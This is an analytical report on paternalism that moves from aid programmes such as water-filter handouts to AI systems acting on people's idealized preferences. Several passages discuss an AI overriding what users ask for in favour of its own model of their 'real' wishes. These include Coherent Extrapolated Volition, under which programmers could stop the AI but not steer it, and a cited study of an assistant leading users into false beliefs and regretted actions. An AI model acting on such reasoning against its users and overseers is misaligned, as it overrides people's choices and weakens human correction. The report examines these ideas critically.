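# Improving lives without the recipients' endorsement: expert-designed welfare schemes and AI that acts on idealized preferences

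## Preferences, endorsement and what a refusal can mean

Governments, aid agencies, doctors and, more recently, AI systems make decisions meant to improve other people's lives. They often know things those people do not, such as which bacteria live in a river or how much a worker will need in retirement. In this report, the planner is whoever designs and carries out such an improvement, and the recipients are the people it is meant to help. The central question is what a planner should do when it has good reason to expect a change to improve recipients' lives, but they do not want it, or accept it and then abandon it. Philosophers usually discuss this as paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Historians and political scientists encounter it in large state schemes, many of which rested on what James C. Scott calls high modernism, the confidence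 that experts can redesign a society from above on scientific principles.

### A town that stops using its filters

In a hypothetical river town of four hundred households, children often fall ill with diarrhoea. A health agency finds bacteria in the water and gives every household a free filter. Nearly all accept, and many thank the staff. A year later, most of the filters are unused, a few are used to store maize, and people drink from the river again.

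The town is invented, but real programmes have had similar results. *Climate and Health Co-Benefits in Low-Income Countries* reports three surveys of households taken after a carbon-financed programme handed out water filters in Kenya. Among households that had received a filter, 29% said they had filtered their stored drinking water at six months, 27% at eighteen months, and 7% after two to three years. Each survey covered different households. Use does not always fall this far. *Effects of adding household water filters to Rwanda’s Community-Based Environmental Health Promotion* describes a trial in which about 95% of households said they used the filter, and three quarters of the filters had water in them at the last visit.

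The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's comparative evaluation, in which they rank one thing above another. An *expressed preference* is what a person, as they are now, says they want or shows they want by choosing. In the invented town, what households said conflicts with what they chose, since they said yes to the filter and then went back to the river. The same conflict can occur in real trials. *Lifestraw Family water filters in low- and middle-income countries*, a review of one brand of filter, includes a trial in which 98.7% of participants said they were currently using the filter, while sensors showed that only 36.8% had filled it on at least half of the days with data.

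Economists call a preference they infer from choice a *revealed preference*. In the simplest definition, a person reveals that X is at least as good as Y by choosing X when Y is also available. In symbols, X ≽ Y if there is a set of options B such that X ∈ C(B) and Y ∈ B, where C(B) is whatever the person chooses from B. By this definition, a mother who dips her cup into the river bucket, with a working filter beside it, reveals that river water is at least as good to her as filtered water.

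That inference depends on how the observer describes the options, which may have been river water now or filtered water in twenty minutes. It also depends on her beliefs, since someone who thinks the river is clean will make the same choice as someone who knows it is dirty but has no time to wait. The philosopher Iason Gabriel describes the general problem, which computer scientists call degeneracy, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). For any observed behaviour, many different goals would make it the best one available.

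An *informed preference* is what a person would want if they were rational and had the relevant information. If the mother saw the agency's test results, understood them, and still chose the river, her informed preference would match her revealed one. More broadly, an *idealized preference* is what a person would want under whatever better conditions the theorist specifies. For the philosopher Richard Arneson, these are thorough deliberation with all the pertinent facts, in a calm mood and without mistakes in reasoning. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *extrapolated volition* for idealized preferences that an AI would work out and act on.

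*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. On a material view, the town is better off when its people have clean water and healthy children. A second view identifies welfare with getting what one wishes for. Its defenders usually count only wishes that pass some test of information or reflection, because people wish for things that defeat their own purposes. A third view identifies welfare with states of mind such as happiness. One difficulty for this view is that deprived people can be content, and a related worry is that people form *adaptive preferences* by adjusting to poor options. People can also choose something other than what is best for them because they care about more than themselves. A household might leave its filter unused so that it can keep buying boiled water from a widowed neighbour who has no other income,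 and it need not be mistaken about its own welfare.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines the term more strictly than everyday use does. On its definition, a planner acts paternalistically when it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because it believes the interference will promote the person's welfare, interests or values. Giving away filters does not interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy, but fencing off the river would.

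Soft and hard paternalists could disagree about whether a fence would be justified. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. A *soft paternalist* would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him cross if he still wanted to. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states the general principle that interference can be justifiable only where the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. A *hard paternalist* would sometimes stop a man who knows exactly what he is doing. In the town, a soft paternalist might close the river landing for a week while nurses go from door to door but would then have to reopen it, whereas a hard paternalist could leave it closed.

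Paternalists also differ over which mistakes justify interference. Weak paternalists interfere only when people choose the wrong means to their own ends, as when someone who values safety above all doesn't wear a seat belt. Strong paternalists also interfere with ends they consider mistaken, such as a motorcyclist's preference for wind in the hair over a lower risk of death. A *nudge* is a gentler intervention that changes how a planner presents options without removing any of them or significantly changing the incentives to choose them, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan and letting them leave.

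### Endorsement before, during and after

*Endorsement* is a recipient's own approval of an intervention. A household endorses a filter beforehand if it agrees to take one, during the programme if it keeps the filter full or tells a visitor it is glad to have it, and afterwards if it looks back years later and judges that the agency did right. A recipient may endorse an intervention at any combination of these times. Most of the invented town endorsed the filters beforehand and withdrew their endorsement within the year. Had the agency closed the landing, a family might have resented the closure in March and been grateful for it by the next rainy season. People who know that they neglect the future may agree in advance to a seat-belt law and resent wearing the belt every morning.

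Users may approve of an AI conversation at the time but not afterwards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions with the assistant Claude that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for interactions with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the user might come away with false beliefs, hand a moral judgment to the AI, or let it make a decision that depended on the user's own values. Users rated these interactions above average. But ratings fell well below average where the transcript showed that a user had acted on the AI's words against their own values, and some of those users wrote "it wasn't me". In one kind of case, the user had sent a former partner a message the AI had drafted.

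The comparison does not follow the same people from approval to regret. Expressions of regret were also among the signs used to place conversations in the low-rated group, so its low ratings are less surprising. Users who had adopted false beliefs with the AI's help, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings. This complicates any appeal to later approval, because an intervention can produce the approval that later seems to justify it.

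A planner may also argue that recipients *would* endorse its plan. Contractualists justify some paternalism this way, arguing that we would all agree to it if we had suitable knowledge and motives. This is a claim about idealized preferences, and it needs its own evidence. In the town, it could be true before any resident had approved of anything.

### Four readings of a refusal

Recipients can refuse openly or quietly stop using what they accepted, and the planner has to interpret either response. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of those things but not the final target. A refusal is evidence in the same way, and it has at least four possible explanations.

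| Reading | In the town | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner had the facts wrong | The illness comes from food, or the filters break | In a randomized comparison, households that use the filter as instructed fall ill as often as households without one |
| The planner had the facts right but missed something recipients value | Filtered water tastes flat, and nobody will serve it to guests | Well-informed households still refuse, stand by their reason, and take up a filter that meets it |
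| The recipients were misinformed, short-sighted or blocked by an obstacle | They think clear water is safe, put off the chore, or cannot get a spare part | Use rises and stays up once they have the information, a reminder or the part |
| The recipients accepted the result but objected to being decided for | They resent that the agency never asked them | Households take the same filter on the same terms when they choose it themselves |

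Each reading of a refusal calls for a different response. A planner with the wrong facts should repair or drop the plan, and one that missed a value should redesign it. If recipients object to others deciding for them, the remedy is to change who decides. Planners have a reason to favour the third reading because it alone leaves the original plan intact, so others have reason to ask for evidence. Even if that reading is correct, providing information or a spare part may solve the problem without overriding the refusal.

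A planner can be wrong about local facts. Scott's term mētis, or *local knowledge*, refers to practical knowledge of a particular place and way of life that is hard to write down. *Field Assessment of a Novel Household-Based Water Filtration Device* describes a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo in which 36 of the 290 active filters tested were damaged, 35 of them because rodents had chewed the soft hoses. Eight months after distribution, the researchers counted 68% of respondents with a real filter as current users, yet 83% of adults reported drinking untreated water the day before. A planner who assumed that users would drink only filtered water would have been wrong even if the device had worked perfectly.

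The same trial also offers some evidence for the second reading. Large majorities liked the taste and look of the water, but large majorities also complained. The slow flow was mentioned in 87% of dissatisfaction reports and the small top container in 85%.

Of the complaints, 44% concerned rats. Complaints alone do not establish why people stop using a product. In the Rwandan trial, the time needed to treat water was the filter's least acceptable feature, but nearly everyone reported using the filter. A planner learns more by changing only the disliked feature and seeing whether use recovers.

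*What Point-of-Use Water Treatment Products Do Consumers Use?* reports a trial among poor urban households in Bangladesh that bears on the third reading. Researchers gave households free trial periods with several products and visited four times, at two-month intervals, to explain the dangers of untreated water. Every product greatly reduced *E. coli* when people used it, so the planners were right that the products worked. Yet use of the most popular one, a filter, stayed below 30%. The purchase price and ignorance of the hazard can therefore explain only part of the refusal. Short-sightedness or the daily labour of treating water could explain the rest, and so could the second reading.

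The second and third readings are hard to tell apart in practice, because a slow filter can keep a household from something it wants, or the household can have decided that filtering isn't worth the time. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* separates the two cases by whether a person's judgment is mistaken by a standard internal to her own point of view, including that of her ideal self, or only by a wholly external one. A woman who means to filter the water but keeps running out of time in the evening is falling short of her own standard. Another may understand the risk and still think the twenty minutes better spent with her children. If she is mistaken, it is only by someone else's standard, so the third reading does not fit her.

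The cleanest test of the fourth reading holds the result fixed and varies who decides. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People’s Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, ran such a test with students in Germany, Israel and the United States. The students imagined working for a firm that offered an attractive savings account which locked money away for ten years. Some could choose to have 8% of their salary paid into it each month until they cancelled. Others were told that the government required employers to make the same arrangement the default, and that they could opt out. In Germany, 74% chose to join, but only 42% to 55% stayed in when the arrangement was the government-required default, depending on the order of the questions. In Israel, 79% chose to join and 68% to 70% stayed in, and in the United States, 78% chose to join and 60% to 65% stayed in.

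The students made hypothetical choices with no savings at stake, and Arad and Rubinstein note that an earlier experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues found no change in behaviour when people learned that a default was in place. Distrust of the government could also explain the responses, since someone who distrusts it may take its involvement as a sign that the savings plan is a bad one, which would be a judgment about the result. A second experiment makes that less likely to be the full explanation. Arad and Rubinstein asked about a government rule that would make workplace cafeterias play background music known to steer people away from unhealthy food. At most 4% in any country rejected the goal of healthier eating, yet between 31% and 45% viewed the music negatively, and 55% to 67% preferred green labels on healthy food even if the labels worked less well. Worries about manipulation,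 and about what the government might try next, appeared to drive much of the opposition.

### Three positions

The first position holds that a planner should act on recipients' idealized preferences, even where these conflict with what recipients now say and choose. The second holds that the planner should defer to what recipients say and choose, and should only inform them and make them offers they can decline. The third holds that planner and recipients should decide together, as in *participatory development*, a form of aid in which recipients help to choose, design or run the projects.

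Political theorists have older terms for the first two, *delegate* and *trustee*, which *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. A delegate does what the people it represents want, and a trustee does what it judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them.

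The question arises for AI because a system that models people well could act on its model of a person instead of the person's instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared an AI agent given a person's past choices between lotteries with one given instructions the person had written. The first correctly predicted 74% of the person's later choices and the second 71%. People picked the better agent for themselves no more reliably than chance. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system for inferring users' motivations from their everyday interactions, names paternalism among the risks. The open problems listed in *Positive Alignment* (2026) include when an AI may resist what a user says they want for the sake of that user's longer-term flourishing.

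## The case for acting on what people would want if they knew more

Luke Muehlhauser and a pseudonymous co-author, crazy88, give a simple reason to look beyond what a person asks for. Suppose someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. A bystander who passes them the glass does what they want but doesn't help them, because they wanted the glass only as a way to get a drink.

Defenders of idealized preferences think people make many ordinary choices, such as picking a job, a medicine or a pension plan, based on false beliefs. They argue that a planner who can see the error respects people more by doing what they would want if they knew the truth than by doing what they ask. The planner adds only facts and careful reasoning and takes everything else from the recipient, so it needs no opinion of its own about how people ought to live.

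### The ideal adviser

The idea goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who considered identifying a person's future good with what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. Richard Brandt turned this into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asked how a person's desires would change if they repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. He defined rational desires as those that would survive it.

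The economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones. In a test close to Arneson's, he defined true preferences as those people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He also held that society should not count preferences based on sadism, envy or malice, so even on his account a planner should not act on every informed preference.

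Simple versions of the theory test what is good for a person by imagining them fully informed, but having more information can change what is good for them. Someone who wants to see a film tonight would benefit from looking up the times, yet their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. Philosophers call this kind of error the conditional fallacy.

Peter Railton avoided the problem by making the informed self an adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the version in his 1986 paper "Moral Realism". Start with an actual person, A. Give A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances. Call the result A+. Then ask A+ what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were in A's actual position. In "Facts and Values", from the same year, Railton identifies a person's good with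 the answer. In short:

*x* is good for A if and only if A+, contemplating A's actual situation, would want A to want *x*.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves a familiar glass of milk to settle his stomach. Lonnie-Plus starts with Lonnie's character and tastes, but he also knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which Lonnie cannot tell from how he feels. He knows that milk would make Lonnie worse, that clear fluids would soon make him better, and exactly how little Lonnie will enjoy them. If Lonnie-Plus expected to take Lonnie's place, he would want to choose the clear fluids once there. This conclusion follows from facts about Lonnie's body and his own wish to feel better, not from a rule about what is good for travellers.

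An ideal adviser may disagree with the planner. In the case of the mother in the river town who leaves her filter dry, the agency knows only its test results. Her adviser knows those too, but also knows how filtered water tastes to her, how likely her own children are to fall ill, and how much she values twenty minutes at the end of the day. If her adviser, weighing all this, would have her keep drinking from the river, then river water is better for her by Railton's definition, and the agency is wrong about what is good for her. The definition also doesn't settle who may act on the adviser's answer. Someone could accept the definition and still think that the agency should do no more than talk to her.

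### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) turned a similar idea into a proposal for what an extremely powerful AI should do. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the reasoning behind such proposals, which is that if a self-improving AI could escape human control, its makers would have to give it goals that match what people want before that happened.

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. A helpful friend who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. These actions all respond to the same volition but treat Fred very differently.

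Harder questions require the AI to extrapolate further from the actual Fred. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how trustworthy an extrapolation is. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.

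The AI would work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. He classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation because the Fred of today would protest. The AI would also model how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", because people don't form their values in isolation.

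The AI would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky would weigh wishes by their strength and clarity, not just by how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if our remote future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it is a poor reason to fill anyone's life with them.

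Yudkowsky did not recommend this method to human planners. He wrote that people extrapolate badly and have evolved too strong a tendency to meddle in others' lives "for their own good". He therefore thought a friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, with recognized exceptions such as parents and children. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. People also should not believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought an AI needed different precautions, chiefly because it might extrapolate far better than people and because a mistaken wish could be fatal.

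Those precautions are substantial on paper. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI would have to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. A "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the system off before a point of no return, but they could not steer it. Nobody would have to accept the result as morally right. As people grew wiser and their decisions came closer to their volitions, direct voting could replace the extrapolation.

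The same essay weakens some of this protection. Before publishing it, Yudkowsky decided that the rule that the AI should be slower to act than to forbid might not belong in its initial design, because the rule could block improvements to that design. He acknowledged a "real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, but he refused to write in a bill of rights because he thought the programmers would then be taking over the world. He also guessed that people would be hurt if the AI argued with them or showed them its reasoning, so a person who disliked what the AI did would have little chance to learn why their wiser self was supposed to approve.

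### Nudges and bans

Governments have no Lonnie-Plus to consult, so policy versions of the view rely on rougher tests. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that planners steer people towards choices that make them better off, "as judged by themselves". This makes the chooser's own judgment the standard, but leaves open which version of the chooser does the judging. Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, so their judge is close to Harsanyi's informed person. Because people can decline a nudge, a planner who misjudges what someone would want usually does them limited harm.

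The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudges don't go far enough. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that the evidence of human error used to support nudges also supports bans. She says that people regularly choose poor ways to reach their own goals, that teaching them about their biases doesn't correct those biases, and that a nudge may not reach the people who need help most. Conly would ban cigarettes, limit portion sizes in restaurants and make people save more for retirement. She sets four conditions for coercion: the activity must conflict with people's own long-term goals, the measure must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and it must be more efficient than the alternatives.

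Conly does not want the state to choose anyone's goals, and her argument is persuasive for a smoker who hopes to see their grandchildren grow up but cannot quit. But a ban also applies to the smoker who has studied the mortality tables and prefers to smoke. If such smokers are few, the ban might still pass her cost-benefit test. The justification would then be what most smokers would want, and the well-informed smoker would lose the option to smoke because of other people's mistakes.

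### Why correct desires at all?

David Enoch raises a more basic doubt in "Why Idealize?" (2005). Defenders of ideal advisers are usually subjectivists, who think that things are good for a person because that person desires them. Enoch asks why a subjectivist should correct those desires before relying on them. People check a watch's battery because there is a correct time, which the watch might not show. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to check. A subjectivist who improves someone's information before consulting their desires seems to assume that there is a correct answer about what is good for that person, and that their desires might get it wrong. A planner who makes that assumption can no longer claim to take all its values from the recipient.

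Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire can also be inaccurate because the person is wrong about what the thing they desire would be like. Researchers testing which ice cream someone likes best might have them cleanse their palate between samples, and vary the order of the flavours so that a trace of toothpaste does not always spoil the same one. They can do this without any view about which flavour should win. Similarly, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In Sobel's view, her desire is for the marriage she imagines and not really for the one she would get.

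Enoch also argues that subjectivists chose their theory so that a person's good would not be alien to that person, and that only actual desires can ensure this. Sobel answers that visitors to a new town ask the locals where to eat, and that only a very odd person would refuse to do so because the resulting desires would be alien. This reply is convincing about restaurants, partly because the visitor eats there and judges the food for themselves, but less so about advice that the actual person will never be able to check.

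Enoch conceded that his objection is weaker against subjectivists who want to reform our ordinary idea of value rather than describe it. Sobel points out that many leading defenders of ideal advisers, including Brandt and Railton, presented their theories in that spirit. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if Sobel's answer succeeds, it would justify a planner in giving the adviser an accurate picture of the options, but not in making the adviser kinder, calmer or more ambitious than the person they advise.

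### One mind and many lives

Connie Rosati's 1995 paper "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" raises two objections to using a fully informed version of a person as her adviser, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that the person may not care what her adviser wants. For example, if a woman freely points out her friends' faults, her adviser must be able to empathize with them to understand how this makes them feel. If she lacks empathy herself, she may care no more about the adviser's wishes than a person who hates chocolate cares about the cravings of an imaginary self who loves it. The second objection is that people have ideals about what kind of person to be, which can conflict with their current motives. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* responds by treating those ideals as part of the person's motives.

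Rosati also argues that no such adviser could exist. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity does, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer either.

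Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had also called the approach unworkable, fifteen years before he defended it against Enoch. For example, an adviser who has to compare all the first kisses a person might have can experience only one of them as a first. Theorists could imagine wiping the adviser's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Sobel added that an adviser who had experienced near-perfection might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, much as people might think they would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage. And since a person's outlook changes with age, each of us would have a series of advisers who could disagree.

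Norlin replies that Rosati shows only how hard it is to imagine an ideal adviser, and that a more modest theory could rely on what people would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue that Railton needed a definition of a person's good, which has to be right in every case, whereas Yudkowsky needed a way to find out what that good is, which can sometimes be wrong. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, drawn from different ages and paths of development, and letting them vote and trade as a parliament. No member would have to live every life or lose any memories. They admit that the members might still look down on ordinary lives, and that a parliament chosen at random could be full of mad members.

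These replies help a planner with a narrow question. The agency can compare two ways of getting drinking water without anyone having lived every possible life. Rosati's argument is stronger against a planner who would move herders into towns or replace one religion with another, because the change would alter the person whose judgment is supposed to justify it. A former herder's gratitude after settling in a town may be weak evidence of what he would have chosen as a herder with good information.

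### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Thaler and Sunstein's test assumes that removing a person's errors leaves a definite set of preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject this assumption in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016). They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has produced psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

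The cafeteria that Thaler and Sunstein use to introduce nudging shows why it can be hard to determine what people would want if they knew more. People there tend to take whatever food the manager displays most prominently, so a customer might take cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit comes first. With unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control, that customer would understand what sugar does to them and how displays affect them, but might still find cake more appealing when they see it first. That feeling involves no error of reasoning, so correcting their reasoning does not reveal whether they "really" prefer cake or fruit.

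Sunstein conceded part of this in a later comment, "Better Off, as Judged by Themselves". He argued that the standard works well where people have clear preferences in advance, as when a driver wants the quickest route home, and where they know they lack self-control and would welcome help. But sometimes people would be content with whatever they were steered towards, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. Sunstein accepted that the standard then gives no single answer, because people would also have approved of a different choice by the planner.

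### A self the size of a galaxy

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had long found the idealizing view attractive, examined what happens when the idealization goes very far. Since no human brain could hold full information about the universe, he imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain as large as a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world of light ricocheting between tiny machines, says it is a little like happiness, and thinks the short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be a grave mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that he cannot, or has become an alien with his name.

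An idealizer might answer that it depends on whether galaxy Joe came about in the right way, but Carlsmith finds problems with each candidate for what makes a way right. Facts about the world do not settle whether a person should reflect in a calm mood or a passionate one, or how much weight to give a tidy principle against a strong intuition. The person's present views about good reflection may conflict, or may be ones they would regret, such as a wish to lock in their current beliefs. Appealing to how the person would choose to reflect once idealized is circular. It is also too easy a test to pass, since someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips could well approve of the brainwashing.

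Yudkowsky partly answered the charge of circularity. He agreed that it doesn't help to ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser. But you can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. You can then put the next question to the self who meets that definition, and repeat the process until the answers stop changing.

However, idealizing someone's preferences may have more than one possible result. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would see it as a threat before reading it and as a revelation afterwards. The order in which someone reads, learns and experiences things might also lead them to quite different values. Yudkowsky accepted that extrapolation could have several stable endpoints and was content as long as people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live".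 That is a reasonable hope, but deciding which endpoints are nice requires a standard that extrapolation doesn't supply.

Carlsmith thinks broad agreement among his idealized selves can still show that some choices would be mistakes for him, since few of them would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that remote idealized selves should have more power to forbid than to command. When his idealized selves disagree, Carlsmith thinks he has to decide which to listen to, and that this decision partly creates his values. A planner who made that decision for him could not claim to have discovered what he wanted.

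### Means and ends

Carlsmith suspects that the theory gets some of its appeal from cases in which people choose the wrong means to a goal they already have. In the cases of the bleach, the two boxes and Lonnie's milk, the person already wants a drink, a diamond or a settled stomach, and needs only a fact. Almost everyone accepts this kind of correction. Mill would warn the man about the damaged bridge, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's argument gives no reason not to. Sobel notes that the philosopher Donald Hubin can explain such cases using only what people already want for its own sake, without an ideal adviser.

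Replacing someone's ends needs much more justification. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life would eventually go blank. The game is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. With enough education the hunter might come to care about the board, but it does not follow that working out the answer would help him today.

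Many cases fall between these two. Sobel describes a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. Pineapple might be a new end for them, or only a means to the pleasure they already seek in food. A harder case is the smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Anyone who calls the second desire the real one is taking sides between two of the smoker's ends. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin feared that rulers would do this in the name of a "higher self".

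A planner can tell people what it knows and often learn from their response whether they were wrong about means or rank their ends differently. Many who were wrong only about means will change course themselves. Others will lack the self-control to act on the facts, and Conly's argument is most plausible for them. But the mother who understands the risk and still prefers the time with her children has made no mistake about means, so an agency that closes the landing for her own good is substituting its ranking of her ends for hers.

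## The case for deferring to what people say and choose

Defenders of deference give four reasons why the agency should not close the river landing against the mother's wishes. She may know things about her own life that the agency doesn't. Clean water may do less for her if she sees no value in it. She may have the right to decide, even if she decides badly. And it is dangerous to let an agency overrule people on the grounds that they "really" want something else.

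Writers often treat these arguments as one, but giving the planner better information would affect them differently. Suppose the agency knew everything relevant: each child's chance of falling ill, how the water tastes to each person, and how each family would look back on the closure in ten years.

### Who knows the circumstances

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A government that overrules someone for their own good must rely on general presumptions, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit that person. For example, an agency might presume that families gain from filtering their water, which could be true of the town as a whole but false of a household that already boils it. Mill concludes that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will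 probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made a related argument against central economic planning. With all the relevant information in hand, he wrote, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic, and economists had already worked out what a solution must look like. The rate at which people would trade one good for another has to be the same everywhere. For clean water *w* and free time *t*, and any two households A and B who have some of each:

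MRS_A(*w*, *t*) = MRS_B(*w*, *t*)

A household's marginal rate of substitution (MRS) here is the amount of time it would give up for a little more water. Suppose household A would give up thirty minutes for another ten litres, while household B values ten litres at only five minutes. Because their rates differ, both would gain if B gave A ten litres in return for fifteen minutes of help with the cooking.

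A planner who wanted to arrange all such exchanges would need to know every household's rate, and the rates change when a child falls ill or the harvest begins. Hayek argued that nobody ever has all this information. It is scattered among people who each know a little about particular places and moments, such as the shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Official statistics lose much of it because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. Scott's idea of local knowledge overlaps with this, though Hayek was mainly interested in how market prices let strangers use what others know.

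Hayek thought that people on the spot need information from elsewhere as well as their own knowledge, and prices often supply it. A mother cannot learn from prices how many bacteria are in the river, so in her case his argument supports giving her the test results and then leaving the choice to her.

This argument would fail against an all-knowing agency, as Hayek's own opening implies, because such an agency would face only a problem of logic. It could even predict knowledge that doesn't exist yet, such as what a family will think of a filter after living with it for a month. With real planners, the argument weakens the more they know about the subject in question. A health agency may know far more than the mother about *E. coli* and far less about her evenings. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that reasoning from consequences in this way can give Mill only a presumption against interference,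 never an absolute ban.

Mill also had an argument that applies even to a well-informed planner. He allowed that someone might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm without using their own judgment, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He thought people develop judgment by using it, as they do muscles. Giving the agency better information would not give the mother that exercise. But a planner who knew everything would know how much she stood to lose, and could weigh that loss against a sick child.

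### Whether a benefit counts if the person doesn't value it

Another argument rests on what philosophers now call the endorsement constraint, the view that nothing adds to the value of a person's life unless that person endorses it as valuable. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this view in *Justice and the Good Life* (1990) and in essays later collected in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000).

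Dworkin contrasted his view with an additive view, on which something such as friendship or prayer can improve a person's life whether or not the person sees any value in it, and endorsement adds a bit more. On Dworkin's view, such things add nothing to a life without the person's endorsement. A state that forces an unbeliever to pray every day therefore does not improve that person's life, however valuable prayer may be for believers.

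The endorsement constraint applies to what Dworkin called critical interests, the things a person thinks they would be wrong not to want, such as being close to their children. He distinguished these from volitional interests, which people have only because they happen to want something, such as to sail well. A seat-belt law can serve drivers' existing wish to stay alive, so the constraint doesn't rule it out.

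For the same reason, the constraint gives the mother less protection than it seems to. She already values her children's health. If closing the landing made them healthier, it would add something she endorses, even if she hated the closure. The constraint also does little to limit a planner who only takes away bad options. A city that shuts its casinos doesn't need gamblers to endorse the closure, as long as they value what they do instead.

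Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, rejects the constraint. He argues that for some important mistakes it is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. The constraint can be hard to believe in cases like that of a doctor who saves hundreds of patients but, because of depression, sees no worth in any of it. It seems wrong to conclude that her work added nothing to her life. Wilkinson also argues that the constraint can't be applied sensibly when people change their minds. For example, a monk might endorse thirty years of prayer and then lose his faith at sixty. Those years were good for him if his opinion at the time counts, but not if his final opinion does, in which case a deathbed conversion could make them good again.

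More knowledge would not turn an unendorsed benefit into an endorsed one, so the constraint would still apply to an all-knowing agency. It would restrict such an agency much less than it restricts a real one, though, because the agency could predict which changes people would come to value and impose only those. Dworkin accepted that a child's later endorsement can justify having made the child practise the piano. He added that later approval doesn't count if the planner won it by weakening the person's ability to reflect. This condition excludes approval won by indoctrination and casts doubt on users' approval of AI conversations that misled them.

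### The right to decide badly

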